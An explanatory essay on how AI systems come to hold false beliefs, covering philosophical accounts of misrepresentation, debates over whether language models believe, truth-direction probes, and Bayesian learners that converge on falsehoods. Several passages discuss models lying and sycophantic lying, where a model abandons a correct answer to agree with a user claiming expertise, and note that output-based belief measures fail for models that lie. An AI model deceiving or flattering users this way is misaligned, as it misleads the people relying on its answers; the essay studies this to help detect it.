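# How AI systems come to hold false beliefs, and what keeps their beliefs accurate

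## What it means for an AI system to believe something false

An AI system that learns from data builds up information about the world and uses it to answer questions, sort images, play games or operate a computer. Some of this information is false, and researchers and journalists often call it a false belief, a term borrowed from human psychology. Philosophers disagree about whether the term fits. The disagreement sharpened with large language models, which write text by predicting it one piece at a time, because they make fluent statements about nearly everything and some of those statements are wrong.

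A user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney" instead of Canberra. There are at least five possible explanations for this error.

An AI system that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia may have a false belief. In that case it internally represents Sydney as the capital, and the same error will appear elsewhere, for instance when the user asks which city to fly to for a meeting at the Australian parliament. The system may instead be ignorant, with nothing stored on the matter. It then outputs "Sydney" only because the word is a plausible answer, and it may answer "Melbourne" to the same question tomorrow. It may also be guessing from partial information. For example, it may lean 45 per cent towards Sydney and 40 per cent towards Canberra, and answer "Sydney" without giving those odds. Another possibility is that it is lying. *Beliefs and Behavior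 in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) points out that deception means knowingly misleading someone, so a lying system must represent Canberra as the capital and still output "Sydney". Finally, the system may be playing a role. If the user had earlier asked it to play a quiz contestant who is hopeless at geography, "Sydney" is a good answer.

An AI system can give the same wrong answer to a geography question for different reasons, such as ignorance or lying. To find the right explanation, somebody has to look at what else the system does. This matters because the fixes differ. More geography in the training data may cure ignorance, but it won't stop a system from lying about what it already knows.

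Here, a belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, guides what the system says and does, and is defective if the world is not that way. A belief is false when it has this defect. The answer a system gives when asked for its view is its stated belief, which can differ from the belief that guides its behavior. The condition about defects needs defending first, because without it nothing inside a machine could be false.

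### Why falsity needs a standard

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses animal tracks in snow to distinguish information from knowledge. The tracks carry information about which animals have passed, and a person can learn from them, but the snow doesn't know anything. The snow can't be wrong either. If a prankster presses a carved wolf's paw into it, the snow takes the shape of the carving, and only a person who reads the print as a wolf's is mistaken.

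It is hard to explain how an internal state can represent something falsely. Philosophers call this the problem of misrepresentation. Suppose that a state represents whatever causes it. If wolves usually cause the state, but a large dog at dusk sometimes does too, then the state represents "wolf or large dog at dusk" and is correct both times. Every apparent error would accurately represent a broader category. For error to be possible, something besides the causes has to determine what the state should respond to.

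Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, two American philosophers who worked on the problem in the 1980s, used function to explain how a representation can be false. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts kept their owners alive by pumping it. A heart that has stopped still has that function but is failing at it. Representations can have functions in the same way. The standard example is a frog, whose visual system contains cells that fire when a small dark thing moves across its view, triggering a snap of the tongue. In a pond the small dark thing is usually an insect, but the frog also snaps at a pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. Frogs have these cells because the firing led their ancestors to food. A pellet isn't food, so the frog's representation is wrong by that standard, even though the cells fired as they were wired to.

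This answer doesn't settle whether evolution selected the cells for detecting food, flies, or small dark moving things, since in the pond these occurred together. Millikan chooses food, because that is what the rest of the frog needs from the signal. Other philosophers choose small dark moving things, and on their view the frog's eye made no error about the pellet, and the frog was just unlucky to snap at it.

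The same dispute arises over a well-known image classifier. In 2016 the computer scientists Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately built a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Given a husky on snow, the classifier output "wolf". Training plays the role of evolution here, since an algorithm adjusted the classifier until its outputs matched the labels. Judged by those labels, the classifier's job is to detect wolves, and it misrepresents the husky. But a snow detector and a wolf detector would score equally well on those 20 photographs, so it is just as defensible to say that the internal state correctly registers snow and the error enters when the classifier converts snow into the word "wolf". The output is false either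 way, but the interpretation affects how to fix it. If the state is a working snow detector, training on another thousand wolves on snow will only reinforce it, and the classifier needs examples of wolves on grass and dogs on snow.

### Whether a language model's states answer to truth

A language model acquires its information in stages. In pretraining, developers feed it the opening of a passage from a very large body of text, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store its lasting knowledge, to give the actual next token a higher probability. After many repetitions, the model predicts text fluently. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses,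 and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make those that earn a reward more likely. In the most familiar version, people rate competing answers, and a second model, trained to predict their ratings, supplies the reward.

Hofweber and colleagues compare belief with imagination to ask whether any state that comes out of this process has truth as its standard. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but he is mistaken if he believes it. The belief is defective even if it makes him a more confident cook. Falsity alone is therefore enough to make a belief defective, while other states can represent something false without being defective.

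In a model that has only been pretrained, the sole function of the internal states is to help assign the right probabilities to the next token. A state that represents the world falsely serves that function well if it improves the predictions. Having a full internal model of the world would not change this, because a simplified and inaccurate one might predict the text more efficiently. Hofweber and colleagues therefore hold that pretrained models as such do not generally have beliefs, even assuming, as they do for the sake of argument, that the states represent things.

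When raters reward truthful answers, later training selects the states behind those answers partly for their truth, and the states can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues allow two other routes to belief: a perceptual link such as a camera, and pretraining on text that developers chose because it was true, rather than text that merely happens to be true. They also admit that the route through human feedback has a weakness, because raters reward what they take to be true. A model that learned "Sydney" from raters who thought it was correct has arguably done what it was trained to do.

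Millikan's account of the frog suggests an objection to the verdict on pretraining. Evolution selected frogs for leaving offspring, and detecting food mattered only as a means to that, yet Millikan still gives the frog's signal the job of detecting food. By the same reasoning, a state that lowers prediction error by representing capital cities correctly would have the job of representing them correctly, well before human raters are involved. This seems right, but only for states that helped with prediction because they were accurate. A state that stores a popular myth, and so helps to predict the writing of people who repeat it, would be doing its job even though it is false.

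### The sceptics

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has argued that a chatbot is better described as playing characters than as believing anything. He and two colleagues illustrated this view with a guessing game in which the chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers questions about it. If a user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never had one in mind. On this view, asking whether the chatbot believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia is like trying to tell what an actor believes from his lines.

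In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) accept the idea that language models have characters, and try to measure them. They treat a belief as a pattern in a model's outputs and test how consistent the pattern is. One test uses linked statements, such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings". A model that affirms the first two and denies the third loses a point for coherence. Scores varied between models and were only loosely related to size. In one family, from the French company Mistral, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions scored the same as its pretrained counterpart. That result fits poorly with the argument from function, which holds that two models can behave alike even if only one has beliefs. It doesn't refute the argument, because instruction tuning need not reward truth. Ward and colleagues concede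 that multiple-choice questions provide only limited evidence about belief.

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that a chatbot's false outputs are neither lies nor honest mistakes, because a chatbot has no concern with the truth. They use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech produced with indifference to its truth. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) draws on the way training works to make a related argument that if a language model has any implicit beliefs, they are about the statistical correlations between tokens rather than about the world.

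In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) think that calling language models indifferent to truth because they are trained to predict text confuses a system's goal with its method. Natural selection shaped humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in many domains because doing so helps them reproduce. A model trained to predict text may track the truth for the same reason. This reply answers an objection but doesn't show that any model tracks the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge this, calling truth-tracking a live hypothesis and accepting that no model may turn out to do it. Their reply also doesn't fully answer Hofweber and colleagues, who agree that a true picture of the world may help with prediction but deny that this makes truth the standard that applies to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein defend language models against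 a related objection, that memorised text and shallow shortcuts explain all their behaviour.

On one view, only a conscious being can believe. John Searle, for example, held that every genuine mental state must be at least potentially conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel avoids the problem with a new term, "belief*", which Ward and colleagues describe as keeping the dispositions to behave and reason in certain ways while leaving out experience. Belief* is enough for studying error, because a system with no inner life can still send a traveller to Sydney for a meeting in Canberra.

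### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

Daniel Dennett held that having beliefs is simply being a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as rational and assuming it has beliefs and desires. On this view, if the method works on a chess computer, the computer has beliefs, however it works inside.

Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into an experiment. They took 500 cases from each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf among the players of a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave a model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision $j$ the assumed relation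 is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$. The constant $\alpha_j$ shifts the point at which the answer tips from no to yes, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply it tips. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely. Some such restriction is essential, since a single real number can in principle encode any behaviour at all, and without it the test would be empty.

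Smolin and Wilder tested whether $z$, inferred from some of the responses, predicted the others. For highly capable models, it ordered the held-out responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent by chance. The best models remained predictable even in a domain not used in the fitting, while weaker models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder also worded the same decision in three ways: act if the probability exceeds one third; treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm; take a bet that gains two points or loses one. These instructions are equivalent for anyone who simply maximises expected value. The weaker models changed their threshold with the wording, and often acted less readily when the decision was a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

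This is good evidence that "belief" earns its keep as a tool of prediction, at least for one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every number and still deny that the models believe anything. For false belief there is a more specific gap. The method works from outputs, so a system that represented Canberra as the capital and consistently acted as if it were Sydney would get credit for believing in Sydney. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own measure of how strongly a model believes a claim $p$. They ask "Is it the case that $p$?", add up the probabilities of every way of assenting, $as(p)$, and of every way of dissenting, $ds(p)$, and take

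$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}.$$

The ratio ignores evasive replies, which is a neat feature. It does not work for models that have learned to lie.

### Four criteria for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look for beliefs in a language model's internal states rather than in its behaviour. They note that observers have less rich behaviour to study in language models than in people, but much better access to the internal workings, since every internal number can be inspected. They propose four criteria, each of which an internal state must meet to some degree before it is useful to call it a belief.

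One requirement for counting a model's internal state as a belief is that it be accurate on settled questions where the model has every reason to be right. A state that tracks sentence length fails, because it gives the same reading for long truths and long falsehoods. Requiring accuracy helps researchers find false beliefs, because they can look for them once their method reliably finds true ones. Herrmann and Levinstein follow Donald Davidson's account of how to interpret a speaker of an unknown language, in which the interpreter starts with simple matters such as whether it is raining, assumes that the speaker is mostly right about them, and leaves subjects like monetary policy for later.

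Coherence requires that the state be logically consistent and not change when a sentence is reworded. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, while "Paris is in France" and its negation, "Paris is not in France", should get opposite readings.

Uniformity means that one way of reading the state works across subjects. A state fails this test if it separates true from false comparisons of numbers but can't do the same for claims about the locations of cities. The model might still be tracking truth in a different way for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement that may or may not be met depending on the tools available for reading models.

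The last criterion is use: the model must draw on the state in working out what to output. A state could match the truth perfectly and fail because nothing downstream depends on it. Researchers check by intervention. Ask a model what to carry in the rain, with an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on offer, and it should pick the umbrella. Now alter the activation that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry", pushing it towards falsity. If the answer changes to the newspaper, the model was using that state. (Experimenters who plant an invented fact in a model need comparable checks on how deeply it has taken.)

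The philosopher Jacqueline Harding lists misrepresentation as a separate condition on internal representations of grammar, meaning that the state must be capable of getting things wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this condition redundant for belief, because a state that assigns truth values can always assign the wrong one. The harder problem is that a state can be accurate and coherent while tracking something other than truth. Test sentences have to be uncontroversial, and the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe.

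### How a probe works, and what it may have found

Researchers look for such states mostly with probes. A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the language model, that they train to read a property such as truth from the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text. They collect some thousands of sentences and label each true or false. They run each one through the model and copy out the activations at one layer for the last token. In this kind of model information flows only forwards, so the last token is the one place that can have gathered something from the whole sentence. Each sentence is now a list $h$ of several thousand numbers. The simplest probe learns a matching list $w$ and computes

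$$\Pr(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h}}.$$

The probe receives only the model's activations for a sentence, not the sentence itself. Training adjusts the probe's weight vector $w$ until true sentences score high and false ones low. Because $w$ is a direction in activation space, researchers call it a "truth direction".

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. After training on other topics, it classified 81 to 83 per cent of a set of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. When they negated the statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is worse than chance. They then added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements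 was still only 53 to 60 per cent. They concluded that the probe had probably learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of a model and found a feature that can be mistaken for truth. They scored probes on a scale where 1 means sorting true and false sentences perfectly, 0.5 is chance and 0 means getting every sentence backwards. In a Llama model with 32 layers, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, as one would expect if those layers represented whether Paris and France go together but ignored the "not". A researcher who tested only affirmative sentences at layer 7 would therefore have mistaken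 the probe for an excellent truth detector. In the middle layers, a direction that also works on negated sentences took over.

Other changes moved the direction too. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence rotated it by almost 90 degrees. A probe trained on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82. These models were small, with 2 to 9 billion weights, and the direction may be more consistent in larger ones.

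Some earlier results were more encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported that truth probes generalise well. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the findings. Working mainly with a model of 70 billion weights, they trained probes on five kinds of truth (by definition, by observation, by logic, within a fiction, and in ethics) and found that a probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the others. These probes failed on sycophantic lying, where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, and scored only about 0.55. But a probe trained on every kind of case did well on all of them, so a general truth direction exists even though probes trained on narrower data miss it. Ying and colleagues conclude that the same model has both general and specialised truth directions.

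They also tested whether a smaller model uses truth directions, by adding them to its activations and measuring how far it favoured correct answers over wrong ones. Most of the specialised directions helped slightly, but the general direction made things slightly worse. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend that a probe can read but the model does not rely on. However, the blend also contained material about sycophancy, which could explain the harm on a purely factual test. This is discouraging in the case of the chatbot that answers "Sydney", because a probe would be most useful for telling a false belief from a lie told to please, and probes trained on plain facts do little better than chance at that.

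### Weights and context

A language model can hold beliefs in its weights or in its context. The weights store what the model learned in training, and they normally stay fixed once it is deployed. If they represent Sydney as the capital of Australia, every conversation starts with that error, and only further training can remove it from the weights. The context is the text the model is currently working from, including instructions, the conversation so far, tool results, and its own earlier output. If someone pastes in a forged news report that the Australian parliament has moved to Sydney, the model could form a false belief that lasts only until the conversation ends. Herrmann and Levinstein also distinguish beliefs that change as training updates the weights from beliefs that change within a single run, and they leave open how stable either kind should be.

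Smolin and Wilder measured how much the context contributes to a belief. They call a set of weights a model, and a set of weights together with a particular context an instance. They tested two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2. For the same case, they had a model write several chains of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before it answers) and asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities was due to which chain of thought the instance had written, since the weights and the question were the same. Responses that followed one chain of thought still helped predict those that followed another, but generally less well than they predicted responses that followed the same one. This is what we would expect if the belief came partly from the shared weights and partly from text the instance had just produced.

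## A statistical learner that becomes certain of a falsehood

A statistical learner can become almost certain of something false without making any calculation errors. Statisticians study a learner that is simpler than a language model. It has a list of hypotheses, gives each one a probability, and changes the probabilities by a fixed rule as data arrives. Nobody wrote down the rule by which a language model revises its answers when new text enters its context. Anyone can see what the simpler learner believes by reading its list, and its rule is meant to make the probabilities accurate, so there is little doubt that truth is the standard for them.

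The rule is Bayes' rule, after the 18th-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, and it is simplest when written in odds. For two hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and some data $D$,

$$\frac{\Pr(A\mid D)}{\Pr(B\mid D)}=\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)}\times\frac{\Pr(D\mid A)}{\Pr(D\mid B)}.$$

The prior odds, $\Pr(A)/\Pr(B)$, are the learner's odds before it sees the data. The likelihood ratio, $\Pr(D\mid A)/\Pr(D\mid B)$, is how many times more probable the data would be if $A$ were true than if $B$ were. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 30 per cent of the time, and a learner starts by giving the two hypotheses equal probability. A head is twice as probable on the 60 per cent hypothesis, so one head moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 in favour of that hypothesis. A tail has probability 0.4 on the 60 per cent hypothesis and 0.7 on the other, so it multiplies the odds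 by 4/7. After one head and one tail, the odds are 8:7.

### When the learner should end up right

Several theorems give conditions under which a learner that follows Bayes' rule ends up believing the truth. Joseph Doob published the best known in 1949, with barely a sketch of a proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full proof. Doob assumed that the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the learner's own prior, that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that no two hypotheses predict the same distribution of data. Then, with probability 1, the learner's probability concentrates around the true hypothesis as observations accumulate.

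The theorem guarantees success "with probability 1", but that probability comes from the learner's own prior. If a learner puts all its probability on one false hypothesis, the theorem still applies, but it guarantees success only if that hypothesis is true. Miller accepts this but thinks it misses what a well-chosen prior can do. If the unknown is a coin's bias, and the prior gives some weight to every part of the range from 0 to 1, then the biases on which the learner could fail form a set of total length zero. The theorem doesn't show whether any particular bias is in that set.

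In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two learners who see the same data but start from different priors. They assumed that the second learner gives probability zero to every event that the first does, a condition called absolute continuity. The second learner can then be certain that the two learners' forecasts of the whole future will become arbitrarily close. According to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), the condition is also essentially necessary.

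Two learners can agree on a falsehood. But if the true process takes the place of the second learner, the theorem implies that the first learner's forecasts converge on the truth, provided that its prior ruled out nothing that can happen. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the theorem, simulates two learners who initially expect heads 11 and 89 per cent of the time. Both watch a coin whose real chance of heads is 65 per cent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next one are about 64 and 65 per cent. Agreement can take much longer with other coins. In further runs, it was slowest for coins that land heads fewer than four times in 1,000, because the learner who initially expected 89 per cent heads had a prior that gave such coins almost no weight.

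Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, designed a learner with a far longer list of hypotheses. It considers every computer program that could be producing the data, and a program that is $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs count for more. Solomonoff assumed only that some computable process $\mu$ generates the data, which need not consist of independent draws. Let $M_t$ be the probability that his learner gives to the next binary digit being 1, and $\mu_t$ the correct probability. He proved in 1978 that

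$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

where $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$. Because the total error is finite over infinitely many forecasts, the individual errors must shrink towards zero. When the data contains no randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit of about 1.4 wrong predictions per bit of a program that generates it. A sequence that a 1,000-bit program can produce therefore costs the learner at most about 1,400 mistakes. The disadvantage is that no computer can run this learner, because its forecasts are incomputable.

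### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Now suppose that the coin is fair, but the learner considers only the 0.3 and 0.6 hypotheses, at equal prior odds. It sees 100 tosses, of which 50 are heads. The probability of that exact sequence is $0.6^{50}\times0.4^{50}=0.24^{50}$ on one hypothesis and $0.3^{50}\times0.7^{50}=0.21^{50}$ on the other. The posterior odds are

$$\frac{\Pr(0.6\mid D)}{\Pr(0.3\mid D)}=1\times\left(\frac{0.24}{0.21}\right)^{50}=\left(\frac{8}{7}\right)^{50}\approx 794.$$

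The learner now gives the 0.6 hypothesis a probability of 99.87 per cent, but the hypothesis is false. More data makes the learner more certain of it. The odds in its favour were only about 2 to 1 after ten tosses with five heads, and they are about $10^{29}$ to 1 after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads.

The odds favour 0.6 whenever the share of heads is above about 44.7 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on getting exactly half heads. A fair coin gives a smaller share in roughly 14 per cent of runs of 100 tosses, and in less than 0.05 per cent of runs of 1,000 tosses.

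The arithmetic is correct, and 0.6 does fit the data better than 0.3. But Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two likelihoods, which doesn't show how badly both hypotheses fit. The learner therefore grew more confident in 0.6 while the evidence against it became overwhelming. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads gives 50 or fewer heads in 100 tosses about 3 per cent of the time, but 500 or fewer in 1,000 tosses only about once in ten billion runs.

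### Which falsehood wins

Robert Berk worked out where such a learner ends up. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, its probability eventually concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses even when none of them is true. These are the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ is the distribution that a hypothesis predicts, the divergence is

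$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

with a term for each possible observation $y$. It measures how much probability the hypothesis loses, on a logarithmic scale, per observation on average, compared with the truth. It is zero only if the two distributions match. For the fair coin, using natural logarithms,

$$D_{KL}(0.5\|0.6)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx0.0204,$$

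$$D_{KL}(0.5\|0.3)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}\approx0.0872.$$

The gap is 0.0668 per toss, which adds up to 6.68 over 100 tosses. Apart from rounding, $e^{6.68}$ matches the earlier odds of 794 to 1. The size of the gap therefore determines how quickly the learner becomes sure.

"Closest" here means having the smallest divergence, not the smallest numerical difference. If a coin's chance of heads is 0.45, exactly halfway between 0.3 and 0.6, its divergence from 0.6 is slightly smaller than its divergence from 0.3 (0.046 against 0.050), so the learner would settle on 0.6.

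Berk also found that when several hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, the learner may never settle on one. Suppose the learner considers 0.4 and 0.6 as the chance of heads instead, and the coin is still fair. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. A lead of 12 heads puts the odds at about 130 to 1. As the tosses continue, heads and tails each repeatedly take a large lead, so the learner keeps switching from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

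Later work extended the result beyond coins. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a version for hypotheses that no finite list of numbers can describe, and economists use Berk's theorem to model people with mistaken assumptions. The theorem applies directly to learners that only observe. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) points out that when a learner's own actions affect its data, Berk's theorem alone isn't enough to determine whether its behaviour will settle down.

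When a learner settles on the closest hypothesis, no other hypothesis on its list would forecast better by the same logarithmic measure. The learner can still lose money if it bets on its forecasts. The coin learner would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and at that price it loses 10 cents per toss on average.

### Priors of zero

The coin learner never had the fair coin on its list. Adding it with a probability of zero would not have helped, since zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. A probability of 1 is just as permanent, because it leaves every rival at zero. QuantEcon gives the example of two learners, one certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.30 and the other certain that it is 0.75. They will always disagree by 45 percentage points about the chance of heads on the next toss, no matter how many tosses they watch.

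The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name "Cromwell's law" for the advice to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues note in *Logical Induction* (2016). The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. A tiny but nonzero prior only delays learning. If the learner starts with odds of a million to one in favour of a 0.6 chance of heads over a fair coin, and half the tosses land heads, it will consider the two equally likely after about 680 tosses.

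When the hypotheses form a continuous range, a learner can give the exact true value a prior probability of zero and still learn it. For example, a prior spread smoothly over all biases from 0 to 1 gives probability zero to every exact value, including 0.5. If the true bias is 0.5, the data can still shift probability into narrow intervals around it, because the prior gives every such interval some probability. But the learner can't recover from a prior of zero on a whole region around the truth.

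### Hypotheses that the data cannot separate

Doob also assumed that no two hypotheses predict the same data. This often fails when the hypotheses are about causes. Suppose that 40 people out of every 100 sleep badly, and that 30 of those 40 and 15 of the other 60 have low moods. One hypothesis is that bad sleep causes low mood. Under this hypothesis, the chance of bad sleep is 40 per cent, and the chance of low mood is 75 per cent after bad sleep and 25 per cent after good sleep. The rival hypothesis is that low mood causes bad sleep. Under that one, the chance of low mood is 45 per cent, and the chance of bad sleep is about 67 per cent with low mood and 18 per cent without. Both hypotheses predict that 30 people in 100 have both problems, and their predictions also match for every other combination of sleep and mood.

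The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1 for every record, and the posterior odds stay equal to the prior odds. A learner that starts out 99 per cent sure of the wrong hypothesis will still be 99 per cent sure after a million records. Its forecasts of further records will be excellent throughout, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not rule out this error.

If a doctor gave everybody a pill that guaranteed good sleep, the hypothesis that sleep affects mood predicts that low mood would fall from 45 to 25 per cent, while the rival hypothesis predicts no change. More data of the same kind will never settle which is right, but a randomised trial would do so quickly.

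### Making room for the truth

The obvious remedy is to add the fair coin to the coin learner's list of hypotheses. Suppose the learner gives the fair coin 1 per cent of its prior and splits the rest equally between coins with a 0.3 and a 0.6 probability of heads. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds still favour the 0.6 coin over the fair coin by about 6 to 1. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, they favour the fair coin by about 15 million to 1.

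This works if somebody thinks of adding the fair coin. A more cautious designer would include every bias from 0 to 1, but those hypotheses would still all treat the tosses as independent. Suppose a device strictly alternates between heads and tails. It gives 50 heads in 100 tosses, so the learner becomes confident that it is watching a fair coin and never detects the pattern that makes every toss predictable.

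Covering such patterns takes more hypotheses, which means more computing and usually more data, and Solomonoff's learner is the extreme case. Very large sets of hypotheses also weaken the guarantees. Miller warns that when a hypothesis has to specify a whole curve instead of a few numbers, the set of truths on which the learner may fail can be very large, even if the prior seems well chosen. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman gave an example in which a learner estimating the centre of a distribution of unknown shape can go wrong even though its prior covers the neighbourhood of the truth. Examples like this convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for such problems, according to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016). Lorraine Schwartz had already published conditions in 1965 under which the learner does converge to the truth, but her theorem got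 little attention at first.

Another remedy is to check the leading hypothesis against data it should predict, as well as comparing it with its rivals. A statistician who calculates how often a 0.6 coin gives 500 or fewer heads in 1,000 tosses finds that it happens once in ten billion runs, and rejects the hypothesis. Bayes' rule doesn't include this check, so the statistician has to add it. The check works without any idea of what the right hypothesis might be, which makes it the most useful remedy here for the effort it takes. But if the statistician rejects a hypothesis whenever it gives the result a probability below 5 per cent, about one in 20 checks of a true hypothesis will wrongly reject it. A check also detects only the kinds of error it tests for. Counting heads would never expose the alternating device, but counting how often heads follows tails would expose it at once.

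The learner can also keep some probability for "none of these", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. But Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data if the catch-all were true, and nobody can calculate that for a hypothesis that specifies only that the others are wrong. One stand-in is a vague hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly over all biases. If it starts with 1 per cent, then after 100 tosses with 50 heads it is no more probable relative to 0.6 than it was at the start. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, it is favoured over 0.6 by nearly 600,000 to 1. That lead is about 25 times smaller than the explicit fair coin's, because the vague hypothesis spreads its probability over all biases. A stand-in like this is still one more hypothesis on the list, and a learner that included it would also fail to detect the alternating device.

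Even a catch-all hypothesis that works shows only that the learner's other hypotheses are inadequate. Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's equations got Mercury's orbit slightly wrong before Einstein found a theory that got it right. Garrabrant and colleagues use this case to show what Bayes' rule leaves out. An ideal Bayesian has every hypothesis in mind from the start, while scientists have to invent new theories and then count old evidence in their favour.

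### Learners that cannot work everything out

So far we have assumed that the learner immediately knows everything each hypothesis implies, which no real learner does. If the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a perfect Bayesian to be at least as sure of it as of $1+1=2$. But someone who hasn't computed the digit would reasonably give it a probability of 10 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction as a standard for learners who haven't worked out everything their beliefs imply, and gave an algorithm that meets it.

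Garrabrant and colleagues treat the learner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70 per cent is a price of 70 cents. A slow theorem prover publishes proofs day by day, and traders, which are computer programs, buy or sell shares based on the prices. Suppose the market leaves "$1+1=2$" at 50 cents for ever. A trader who buys one share a day makes 50 cents a day once the proof is out, and never risks more than a fixed amount. They say that a trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not. The learner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one whose computing time grows at a manageable rate) can exploit the market.

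The algorithm combines all such traders into one large firm, giving each a budget and giving those later in the list smaller stakes. Every day it looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders must respond smoothly to changes in price, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one does neither at some price in between.

This condition implies that the probabilities converge, and that in the limit they are consistent with each other and equal 1 for every provable statement. A logical inductor can also assign accurate probabilities to statements before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once, and the only way to verify a given output may be to run the program for a very long time. A logical inductor eventually learns the pattern and, by day $n$, assigns a probability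 near 1 to the claim that the $n$th output is 0, 1 or 2, however long the program would take to run. For digits of $\pi$ that no fast method can predict, it learns to give each possible value a probability of 10 per cent. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its probability never converges to 0 or 1.

The guarantee holds only "eventually", which means from some day onwards, with no limit on how late that day is. If somebody replaced the first billion days of prices with nonsense, the market would still qualify as a logical inductor, even though it could be confidently wrong about anything during those days.

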